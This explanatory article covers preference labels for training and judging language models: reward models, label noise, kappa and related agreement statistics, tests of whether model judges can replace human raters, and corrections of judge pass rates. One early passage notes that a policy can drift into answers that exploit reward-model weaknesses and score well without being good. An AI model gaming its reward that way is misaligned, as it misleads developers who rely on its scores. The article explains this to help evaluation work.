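# Human and AI Preference Labels for Complex Tasks: Agreement and Reliability

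## What preference labels are and how agreement between raters is measured

A preference label is a recorded judgment that one output of an AI system is better than another. Developers use these labels to train language models and to compare finished ones. People used to provide nearly all of the labels, but language models now provide many. How far a model's labels can replace a person's depends on the task. It also depends on the statistic used to measure agreement, because the same set of labels can show high percent agreement but a low chance-corrected coefficient.

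*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how raters split over length with two chatbot answers to a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other explains in 53 words that it depends on personal taste. One rater might like the list and pick the long answer, while another might think the question deserved a couple of sentences and pick the short one. Neither choice would be a mistake, but a training set usually keeps only one label per pair. The example comes from MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs, each labeled by four people.

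Human raters are people who give labels, including crowdworkers, trained contractors and experts. A model judge is a language model that has been prompted or specially trained to do the same job. When comparing pairs does not suit the task, raters give a grade or a pass/fail verdict instead, often using a rubric (a written list of criteria). The statistics in this section apply to all of these raters and label types.

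### From a label to a trained model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard way of training on preference labels. Developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and fine-tune it on good answers written by people. Such answers are expensive, and for qualities like tone or tact nobody can write down the one correct response. Comparing two answers is much easier, so developers next have the model produce several answers to each prompt and collect labels on which is better.

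Those labels train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward *r*. Training adjusts the numbers until the difference between two answers predicts which one raters prefer:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. If the two answers have equal rewards, there is a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is one point higher, and to 88% if it is two points higher. The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding five points to every answer's reward would not change them.

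In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the policy towards answers with high scores. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from where it started, since it could otherwise drift into answers that exploit weaknesses of the reward model and score well without being good. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model supplies the labels and the rest can stay the same. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the labels.

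In all these methods, errors in the labels can affect the trained model's behaviour, and the usual checks may miss them. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, after swapping a share of the labels at random. With 10% of labels swapped, accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The gap in reward between preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving at 16% swapped labels for a model with 86 million parameters and at 33% for one with 2 billion. Wu then used the damaged reward models to choose the best of up to 64 answers and scored the choices with an undamaged one. At 50% swapped labels, which is pure noise, the choices were no better than random picks. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores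 would have thought the choices were improving.

It also matters which labels are wrong. Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference in quality left most of the signal intact, while swapping those on the 30% with the smallest difference removed nearly all of it. Honest raters are probably also wrong most often on close pairs, so a given error rate in real data may do more harm than the same rate of random swaps. Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors, because the majority still favors the better answer even if a fifth of labels are wrong by accident. It does not correct systematic errors, which lean the same way across many items.

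In a simulation in *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), a policy reached a win rate of 74.3% when its reward model was trained on clean labels and 48.7% when the labels were noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy and argues that policy training amplifies the noise the reward model has learned from them.

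"Noise" may not be the right word for all of that. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair and found diverging preferences in more than 30% of the examples. Over 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt, and they were mostly not mistakes by the raters. Standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on pairs that had split the raters as on pairs where the raters agreed. A label can therefore accurately record one person's view and still mislead a developer who assumes that everyone shares it.

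### What makes an output hard to judge

Anyone can read both necklace answers in two minutes and form an opinion, but a rater comparing two forty-page reports will skim and may miss a false figure on page 31. Work with many steps, such as a proof or a trajectory (the full record of the steps an AI agent took on a task), is also hard to judge, because one bad step can invalidate everything that depends on it while the ending still looks fine. The rater has to check each step, and a single overall label does not show whether they did.

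Fewer people are qualified to rate tasks that require expertise. Most readers can tell whether a medical answer is clear and polite, but far fewer can tell whether the dose is right. Raters with that expertise are expensive, so a study may collect only one label per item, which makes it impossible to measure agreement between raters.

Some tasks have no checkable answer. A sum has a correct result and a program can at least be run against tests, but if two raters disagree about a strategy memo, no outside fact settles the matter. Vague requests make this worse because raters may interpret the task differently. For example, one prompt in the data of Zhang and colleagues reads "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One answer introduces itself as a database server and describes its strengths, while the other prints a command prompt and waits for input. Which is better depends on what the user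 meant.

### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items that two raters label the same way. Suppose a human and a model each label 200 pairs of answers and must pick the first or the second answer in each pair.

| | Judge picks first | Judge picks second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human picks first** | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| **Human picks second** | 19 | 81 | 100 |
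| **Total** | 100 | 100 | 200 |

They agree on 81 + 81 = 162 pairs, or 81%. That sounds close to perfect until one remembers that two people tossing coins would agree on about half the pairs. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, kappa, that takes this into account:

kappa = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater used each label just as often but assigned labels without looking at the items. In the table, the human and the judge each pick the first answer half the time, so by chance both would pick it in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of cases. The same is true of the second answer, so pₑ = 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and kappa = (0.81 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.62. The observed agreement is therefore 62% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value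 means less agreement than chance.

When pₑ is 0.5, kappa equals 2pₒ − 1, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.50 and 90% gives 0.80. This applies to many preference labels, because if the experimenter shuffles the order of the answers and doesn't allow ties, a rater without a strong position bias will pick "first" about half the time, which makes pₑ about 0.5. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a validation with 0.80 raw agreement and a kappa of 0.59, and links the gap to cases where one rating category dominates. But 80% agreement on balanced two-way labels already gives a kappa of 0.60, so if the labels were two-way, ordinary chance correction accounts for the whole gap.

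### When one verdict dominates

Pass/fail verdicts are often lopsided, and then kappa can behave in ways that surprise people. Suppose that both raters pass 90% of 200 outputs.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human passes** | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| **Human fails** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 180 | 20 | 200 |

Raw agreement is 170 out of 200, or 85%, which is higher than in the first table. But expected agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17.

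The formula is not at fault, because high raw agreement shows very little when most outputs get the same label. A judge that passed every output without reading it would agree with this human rater on 90% of them, five points more than the judge in the table, but its kappa would be exactly 0.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the extreme case. The researchers ran 21 model judges on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is the accepted winner. The standard way of loading the data puts the winner first every time. Because the reference label is then always "first", expected agreement equals observed agreement, and kappa is 0 however good the judge is. After the researchers shuffled the order, kappas on the same benchmark were between 0.62 and 0.90.

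Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show that kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict dominates. Their example uses real verdicts from two veterinary examiners on whether dogs were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 of 60 left eyes (88%), but 52 of those agreements were "yes" and only one was "no", and kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rebalanced the agreements to 27 yeses and 26 noes and left the seven disagreements unchanged, kappa rose to 0.77. In their simulations, kappa was most stable when the more common verdict covered no more than 75% of the items. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports visible problems from a lower share, 60%.

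Statisticians have proposed replacements. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa sets expected agreement at 0.5 regardless of the data, which gives 0.70 for the table above. Another coefficient, AC1, sets expected agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of passes. Expected agreement is then 0.18 for this table, and AC1 is 0.82. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds AC1 much less affected by lopsided data. But 0.17, 0.70 and 0.82 all describe the same 200 outputs and differ only in how they define chance agreement, so choosing the highest doesn't solve the problem.

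Looking at each verdict separately is more informative, and Kowalska and colleagues recommend positive and negative agreement. If *a* is the number of outputs both raters passed, *d* the number both failed, and *b* and *c* the counts of the two kinds of disagreement, positive agreement is 2a / (2a + b + c) and negative agreement is 2d / (2d + b + c). In the table, positive agreement is 0.92 and negative agreement is 0.25. At least one rater failed 35 of the outputs, but both failed only five of them. The low kappa was therefore the better warning for a developer who wants to use the labels to catch bad outputs.

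Macro-F1, a common score in machine learning, treats one rater's labels as the reference. For each category, precision is the share of the items the judge put there that belong there, and recall is the share of the items belonging there that the judge found. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over all categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. With two verdicts, the F1 scores equal the positive and negative agreement just described, so macro-F1 for the table is (0.92 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.58. The judge that passes everything gets 0.47. Macro-F1 suits tasks where one must find rare failures, but it does not correct for chance, so its values are not comparable with kappas.

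### Ordered grades and more than two raters

Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike. For a preference between two answers that is fair enough. For grades it throws information away, since a 4 against a 5 is a small quarrel and a 1 against a 5 is a large one. Weighted kappa charges each disagreement according to its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement / weighted disagreement expected by chance)

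Weighted kappa usually weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two grades, so a disagreement of one step counts as 1, two steps as 4, and four steps as 16. Suppose two raters grade 90 answers on a three-step scale, each uses every grade 30 times, and they agree on 50 answers. Plain kappa is 0.33 no matter how far apart their grades are on the other 40. Quadratic weighted kappa is 0.67 if all 40 disagreements are between neighbouring grades, and −0.33 if all 40 are between the bottom and top grades. The statistic also works for preferences that come in strengths, such as "slightly better" and "much better". Zhang and colleagues use it this way and report values of 0.27 and 0.39 for their two datasets.

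Cohen's kappa compares two raters. With three or more, it can be averaged over all pairs of raters, or Fleiss' kappa can be used instead. Fleiss' kappa is designed for a fixed number of labels per item and allows different people to rate different items. It uses the share of rater pairs that agree on each item. With three raters, that share is 1 when they are unanimous and ⅓ when they split two to one. If three raters are unanimous on 70 of 100 comparisons and split on the other 30, average agreement is 0.70 + 0.30 × ⅓ = 0.80, so the same data can be reported as 70% unanimous or as 80% pairwise agreement. Expected agreement is the sum of the squared overall shares of the labels, which is 0.5 if the two labels are equally common. Fleiss' kappa is then (0.80 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.60.

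In real labelling projects, the number of labels often varies between items, and each rater may see only some of them. HelpSteer2, one of the sets that Zhang and colleagues studied, had three to five labels per pair from roughly 1,000 crowdworkers, each of whom saw only a small part of the data. Krippendorff's alpha can be used on such data because it works with any number of raters and with missing labels. It equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Disagreement can be measured differently for named categories, ranks or numerical scores. Items with only one label are left out because there is no second label to compare. When no labels are missing, the choice between alpha and the kappas often makes little difference. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three experts graded each of 1,994 answers on a three-step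 scale, and both Fleiss' kappa with quadratic weights and alpha with an ordinal distance came to 0.79.

For scores on a continuous scale, such as marks out of 100, researchers often use the intraclass correlation. It splits the variation in the scores into parts and gives the share that comes from real differences between the items:

intraclass correlation = item variance / (item variance + rater variance + leftover variance)

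Rater variance here means that some raters are consistently stricter than others. One version of the intraclass correlation leaves this term out and measures only whether raters order and space the items in the same way. The coefficient can also describe either one rater's scores or the average of several raters' scores, which is more reliable. If a single rater's scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.50, the mean of three such raters has 0.75. Anyone who compares a single model judge with a panel of experts needs to know which of the two figures is reported.

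### Why correlation misses a constant offset

Many studies of model judges report Pearson's *r*, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. It measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together along a straight line, regardless of the line's position. A judge that scores every answer exactly two points below the human rater therefore has a correlation of 1 with that rater, even though their scores never match. Rank correlations such as Spearman's and Kendall's are also unaffected by such constant differences.

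Han and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that scores 0.3 points below people on a scale from 0 to 1 and reaches a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of 0.45. Their test of 54 models suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Of these models, 36 reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

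The effect of an offset depends on how the label is used. If the same judge scores both answers in a pair, the missing two points cancel and the preference is unchanged. If the score decides whether an output clears a pass mark, outputs that people would have passed can fail because of the offset. In pass/fail data, the same problem appears as leniency or severity, and it limits how high kappa can be. For example, if a human rater passes half of all outputs and a judge passes 70%, the two can agree on at most 80%, even if the judge passes every output that the human passed, and kappa cannot exceed 0.60. Moving the judge's pass mark may be enough to fix this, but one can only see that from the totals.

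### What ties do to the figures

So far each rater has had to pick a winner. Many studies also allow ties, and every agreement figure then depends on how the analyst treats them. Suppose two raters compare the same 200 pairs and each calls 60 of them a tie. Both call a tie on 30 pairs, and only one does on another 60. Both pick a winner on the remaining 110 pairs, and they pick the same one on 94 of those.

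| Treatment of ties | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Tie counts as a third label | 62% | 0.43 |
| Half credit when only one rater says tie | 77% | – |
| Drop every pair with a tie | 85% | 0.71 |

(The kappas assume that each rater splits the remaining choices evenly between first and second answers.) None of these treatments is wrong. Dropping ties shows whether two raters who both pick a winner pick the same one, but it also removes the close pairs, which are the hard ones. Counting ties as a label keeps those pairs, but a mild difference in how readily people say "tie" then looks like serious disagreement.

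Treating ties differently in raw agreement and kappa causes confusion. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of chat answers with human labels that include ties, Norman and colleagues report raw agreement of about 85% for the better judges and kappas near 0.48, and they attribute the gap to chance correction. If the three labels are used equally often, the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is one third. Raw agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78, and a kappa of 0.48 would correspond to raw agreement of only 65%. Ties probably explain the discrepancy. The researchers exclude pairs that the human rater called a tie when they compute raw agreement, but they appear to keep those pairs when they compute kappa. If so, more than half of the gap comes from using different sets of pairs, and the rest comes from chance correction.

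Ties can also come from the procedure. Model judges sometimes favour the answer shown first, so researchers often run the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and record a tie if the two verdicts conflict. A judge that strongly favours one position will then produce many ties. If researchers drop these ties, the judge's remaining verdicts may agree very well with people's, but there will be fewer of them.

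### Where "moderate" and "substantial" come from

Papers often describe kappa in words, usually on the scale Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values below 0 are poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and above 0.80 almost perfect. Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these cut-offs, and other scales use different ones. Kowalska and colleagues, who call such cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary", note that their value of 0.18 is slight on this scale and poor on two others. The 0.62 from the first table is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and "fair to good" on Fleiss's. Content analysts, who use Krippendorff's alpha, commonly require at least 0.80 before they rely on data and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80.

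No fixed set of bands could work for every task, because kappa also depends on the number of categories. Suppose two raters are each right 85% of the time and all categories are equally common. Their kappa is 0.49 with two categories, 0.60 with three, 0.66 with five and 0.69 with ten. Their skill is the same in each case, but the Landis–Koch scale rates their agreement as moderate with two categories and substantial with ten. A better yardstick for a model judge is human–human agreement on the same items, measured with the same labels, formula and treatment of ties.

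## What agreement with humans does and does not prove about a model judge

The case for replacing human raters with a model judge usually rests on a short argument:

1. Two human raters give the same label on some share of items, say 68%.
2. The judge gives the same label as a human rater on about 68% of those items.
3. The judge is therefore about as good as a human rater, and a developer can use its labels instead.

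The first two steps are measurements, but the third needs two assumptions that often go unstated. One is that agreement with people correlates with what the labels should capture, such as whether an answer is correct. The other is that an average over the test items also holds for the developer's intended use.

### If raters err independently

Suppose every item has a correct label, one of two, and no rater's mistakes depend on anyone else's. Two raters with accuracies *a* and *b* then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

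P(agree) = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Two human raters who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of items (both right on 64%, both wrong on 4%). A judge with 95% accuracy agrees with each of them on 77%, and a perfect judge on 80%. The 95% judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the raters but gains only nine points of agreement, so "77% agreement with humans" can describe an excellent judge. The range is even narrower with weaker raters. Two raters with 60% accuracy agree with each other on 52% of items and with a perfect judge on 60%.

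Under independence, the argument is sound, and it can be extended to estimate accuracy without an answer key, provided all the raters do better than chance. The formula is equivalent to 2P − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1). If two equally good human raters agree on 68% of items, the left side is 0.36, so 2a − 1 is 0.6 and each rater is 80% accurate. If the judge agrees with a human on 77% of items, the left side is 0.54, which is 0.6 × 0.9, so the judge is 95% accurate. The estimate is rough on small samples because, with 200 items, the 77% has a margin of error of about six points, which gives the judge's estimated accuracy a margin of about ten points.

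### If people and the judge make the same mistakes

A model judge that copied all of a person's labels, including the mistakes, would agree with that person 100% of the time but be no more accurate than they are. Real judges do not match people this closely, but they can be misled by the same things.

Suppose that on 15% of pairs the worse answer looks better, perhaps because it is longer and more confidently worded. Human raters pick the better-looking answer 95% of the time, both on these pairs and on the rest. One model judge does the same. A second judge picks the better answer 95% of the time, regardless of how the answers look.

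| | Accuracy | Agreement with a human rater |
|---|---|---|
| Human rater | 81.5% | 90.5% |
| Judge with the same weakness | 81.5% | 90.5% |
| Judge without it | 95% | 78% |

The usual argument implies that the judge with the weakness could replace a human and the more accurate judge could not. Applying the independence formula to these figures would also get the accuracies exactly backwards, giving 95% for the people and 81.5% for the more accurate judge.

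A developer cannot tell from agreement figures which of these situations applies. Finding out requires an outside standard, such as an answer key or experts who have checked every step. The risk is greatest for judges trained on human labels, because training rewards them for matching the raters even when the raters are wrong.

### A judge that agrees with itself

Developers sometimes report how often a judge repeats its own verdict. Low consistency limits accuracy. If a rater labels the same items twice, choosing between two options, and contradicts itself on 18% of them, one of the two labels must be wrong each time, so its accuracy across both passes cannot exceed 91%. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. A language model set to always choose its most probable output will repeat its verdicts whether or not they are correct.

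*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured both the consistency of model judges and their agreement with humans. Nine people graded 300 answers from a version of GPT-2, a small, old language model, on a scale from 0 to 100. Two small open models from 2024, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, graded each answer three times with a fixed rubric. LLaMA gave the same score all three times on 97.3% of the answers and Qwen on 92.3%. But their scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275 and 0.340, while pairs of people correlated at 0.967 on average.

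LLaMA was the more consistent judge but also the worse one. It scored answers 23 points too high on average, while Qwen scored them 10 points too high. LLaMA's correlation with people was 0.59 on factual questions and 0.03 on mathematics. The two models correlated more with each other (0.53) than either did with people, so checking one against the other would have made both look better than they were. Both are weak judges by the standards of late 2026, and 0.967 is unusually high for human quality scores, so the gap is probably wider here than in most current studies.

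### Agreement on items and agreement on rankings

A benchmark often needs only the right order of systems, which can survive a poor judge. If a system gets a share *s* of items right and a judge of accuracy *j* errs at random, the judge marks this share as right:

(1 − j) + (2j − 1)s

This score rises with the system's accuracy *s* whenever the judge's accuracy *j* is above 0.5. A judge with 60% accuracy scores a system that is right 70% of the time at 54%, and one that is right 80% of the time at 56%. The order is correct, but the ten-point gap has shrunk to two points, and distinguishing that gap from chance would take about 5,000 items per system.

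In a similar result for hate speech, *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?* (Piot, Otero and colleagues, 2025) found that a model can agree poorly with humans on individual posts and still rank classifiers much as human labels do. Three small open models labelled posts from three datasets. The best, Mistral Nemo, reached kappas of about 0.3 with the human majority, and Llama 3.1 8B never got above 0.05. The study then created artificial classifiers by flipping varying shares of the human labels, and compared their ranking under the human labels with their ranking under each model's labels. It measured the match with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Nemo's τ was about 0.95 on all three datasets, and Llama's was between 0.79 and 0.93. A distilled DeepSeek model had a slightly negative kappa on one dataset, and its τ there was −0.75, meaning its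 ranking was mostly reversed.

The formula predicts this pattern, including the reversal. But the flipped labels were random errors, so unlike real systems, none of the artificial systems had a style that a judge might favour. Suppose people prefer system B to system A in 52 of 100 pairs, and the judge agrees with them except on five pairs, where it picks A's longer answer. Agreement is 95%, but the judge prefers A, 53 to 47. A developer who wants a judge for rankings should therefore check its rankings of real systems against human rankings of the same systems.

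### Disagreement as information

All of this assumed that each item has one correct label, an assumption many researchers reject for subjective tasks. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested whether a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, could reproduce the exact scores that each of nine experts gave business proposals on matters such as innovativeness and market size. Without examples, the model matched one expert on 34% of scores and another on 2%. When the researchers edited the model's parameters to fit each expert, adding the expert's written criteria to the expert's background made the results worse for seven of the nine. Lin and colleagues conclude that experts cannot fully put their standards into words, and that their disagreements can reflect real differences in professional judgment.

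On this view, low agreement between humans reflects the task itself, and a judge that always sides with the majority discards part of the data. If 70% of people prefer answer A, two random people agree only 58% of the time, while a judge that always picks A agrees with 70% of people. The judge therefore agrees with people more often than they agree with each other, even though its labels never reflect the preference of the other 30%.

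Some disagreement is still noise. Lin and colleagues note that experts change their scores over time. Having each expert score the same proposals twice would help separate noise from differences in standards, since a difference in standards should show up again and a slip should not. Measures built for subjective tasks do not resolve this either. Piot and colleagues tried one that scales the agreement between two groups by the agreement within each, and their models' scores rose to about 0.4. But part of that rise comes from how little the models agreed with one another, which makes the divisor small.

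*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) argues that most uses of labels require one target per item, so the signal that raters share is what matters. But that target can be a distribution. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, a developer can train the reward model to predict 70%, which in the Bradley–Terry model means a reward difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If every label is A, training instead pushes the difference as high as possible. Estimating the 70% well takes more than a few raters per item. Three raters drawn at random from an evenly split population all agree a quarter of the time, and their labels would then wrongly suggest that everyone has the same preference.

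### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the replacement argument into a statistical procedure. An annotator is simply a rater. The test needs at least three of them and usually 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Leave one annotator out.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the annotator left out. For numerical grades, use the distance from the others' grades instead.
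3. Count how often the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and how often the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's share is significantly above the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the judge is. The suggested values are 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests. The winning rate, ω, is the share of annotators against whom the judge succeeds. It passes if ω is at least 0.5.

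Suppose the judge is closer to the other annotators on 15 of 100 items, the left-out annotator is closer on 20, and they tie on 65. The judge's share is 0.80 and the annotator's is 0.85. With ε at 0.2, the judge wins clearly (t = −2.5), although the annotator did slightly better. With ε at 0.1, the same data are not enough for the judge to win (t = −0.8). The result therefore depends heavily on the allowance, ε. Calderon and colleagues found that nearly every model passed on nearly every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and nearly all failed when it was below 0.05.

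They ran the test on ten datasets with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, Llama 3.1 and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The last two could not process images, so two datasets have only four judges. These are the results without examples in the prompt:

| Dataset and task | Annotators | Judges that passed |
|---|---|---|
| CEBaB-S: star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
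| CEBaB-A: sentiment about aspects of a restaurant | 10 crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing: yes/no questions on climate articles | 4 skilled | 5 of 6 |
| Lesion: features of skin-lesion images | 6 skilled | 2 of 4 |
| WAX: how two associated words are related | 8 crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| LGBTeen: emotional support for queer youth | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts: quality of prompts | 13 skilled | 2 of 6 |
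| KiloGram: descriptions of tangram images | 50 crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |
| MT-Bench: which of two conversations is better | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval: quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |

Judges passed in 25 of 56 attempts, mostly on simple reading tasks. With four worked examples in the prompt, two judges also passed on SummEval. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68% of items, while pairs of experts agreed on 66%. Its winning rate was 0, even though the informal argument might well have justified using it as a judge.

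A model judge may fail the test only because there is too little data, so a failure does not prove that the judge is worse than people. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), each of the 288 annotators rated only ten pairs, which left the winning rate uninformative.

Passing the test is also limited evidence of a judge's quality. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for categorical labels, a judge gets a perfect score by always giving the majority label, so the majority's mistakes count as correct answers. Lopsided data also distort the result. On one aspect of SummEval, factual consistency, people gave the top grade 89% of the time. The Mistral model gave similarly lopsided grades and passed on that aspect, although its correlation with human grades over the whole dataset was only 0.12. Unreliable annotators also make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues want researchers to report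 human–human agreement alongside the test result.

Omar and colleagues, including all three researchers who designed the original test, adapted it for data in which different people rate different items. Their version repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's, and measures how much agreement falls. By default, a judge can pass only if disagreement grows by at most 10%. They tried 18 judges on 20 datasets, including models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, and the judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset pairings. With each judge's best prompt, the count rose to 95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. The task mattered more than the judge, since all the judges passed on restaurant sentiment and none passed on a persuasion dataset.

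One dataset, of small photographs in ten categories, had an answer key, so Omar and colleagues could compare the test's verdicts with each judge's accuracy. The average person was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of judge and prompt were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works where people rarely err, but it is little evidence about tasks where most raters miss the same flaw. Omar and colleagues state that the test cannot detect errors that the judge and humans share.

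They also checked whether judges that passed for the whole pool of raters also passed for each group within it. On a set of conversations that people had rated for safety, four judges passed overall, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

Testing many judges makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied the original test to the grading of student answers in economics and medicine. At least one combination of model and prompt passed on 90 of 103 grading criteria, but only 42% of the 5,787 attempts succeeded. That is about 56 attempts per criterion, so some of these passes were probably luck. A developer who picks a judge this way should test it again on new items.

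### Predicting what a group thinks

Sometimes the target is openly a group's average opinion, for example the share of women who would find a comment toxic. One woman's answer is then a poor estimate, however sincere, because it can only be yes or no. Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, write the expected squared error of an average of *k* estimates as

bias² + γV + (1 − γ)V/k

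where V is the variance of a single estimate around its mean and γ is the correlation between the errors. More estimates shrink only the last term.

If 70% of women find a comment toxic, one randomly chosen woman's answer is an unbiased estimate of that share, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Averaging four women's answers reduces the expected squared error to about 0.05. A model that always guesses 55% has no variance, but its bias of 15 percentage points gives a squared error of 0.0225, slightly lower than the error from averaging nine women's answers. Averaging ten or more is more accurate than the model, and asking the model again doesn't help because it repeats the same guess.

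Amin and colleagues tested this on 120 online comments, each rated by at least 50 members of the group in question. One estimate from a GPT model was about as accurate for women's views as the average of three to five women's answers. It was also more accurate than the guess of a single person asked to predict the group's view, even one who belonged to the group. Models did worse as groups became more specific or less common. People were better than most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would rate differently. Reasoning at length sometimes made the models less accurate, because they shifted from predicting opinions to applying a definition of toxicity.

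The advantage depends on what is being measured. A group's average opinion is the correct answer to a question about opinion, but it doesn't determine whether a proof is valid.

### Correcting a judge's pass rate with a small human sample

A judge that is too unreliable to label single items can still help to estimate a total. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two properties of the judge. Sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. If a share θ of the outputs is good, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes

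p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ)

When half the outputs are good, it passes 60% of them. When 20% are good it passes 42%, and when 90% are good it passes 84%. Weak systems look better than they are and strong ones worse, and any difference between two systems shrinks to 60% of its true size. Solving for θ undoes this:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a pass rate of 60%, the corrected rate is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

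The developer estimates sensitivity and specificity from outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. With 100 good and 100 bad outputs in that sample and unlimited verdicts from the judge, the 95% interval in the example runs from about 41% to 59%. If the developer ignored the judge and had people label 200 random outputs, the interval would run from 43% to 57%, so with a judge this weak, the human labels are more useful on their own. Lee and colleagues show that if sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before adding the judge can reduce the uncertainty. If both are 95%, the interval narrows to about 47% to 53%. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two anonymous chatbots. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

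Prediction-powered inference uses the same human sample differently. It takes the judge's pass rate on all outputs and adds the average difference between human and judge labels in the sample. If the judge passes 60% of all outputs and 58% of the sample, and people pass 50% of the sample, the estimate is 60 + (50 − 58) = 52%. This method often gives more precise estimates, but Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased when the share of good outputs in the sample differs from the share in the full set. The older formula remains unbiased in that case as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Both methods treat the human label as the truth, so if people and the judge share a mistake, the corrected figure estimates the share of outputs people would pass, not the share that are good.

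The judge's sensitivity and specificity may also differ between the systems being compared. Suppose two systems, A and B, are each right half the time, and the judge passes 90% of the correct answers from both. It passes 30% of A's wrong answers but 50% of B's, which are more persuasive. The raw pass rates are 60% for A and 70% for B. If the developer corrects both using the sensitivity and specificity measured on A, the estimates become 50% and 67%, so the correction widens a false gap from 10 points to 17.

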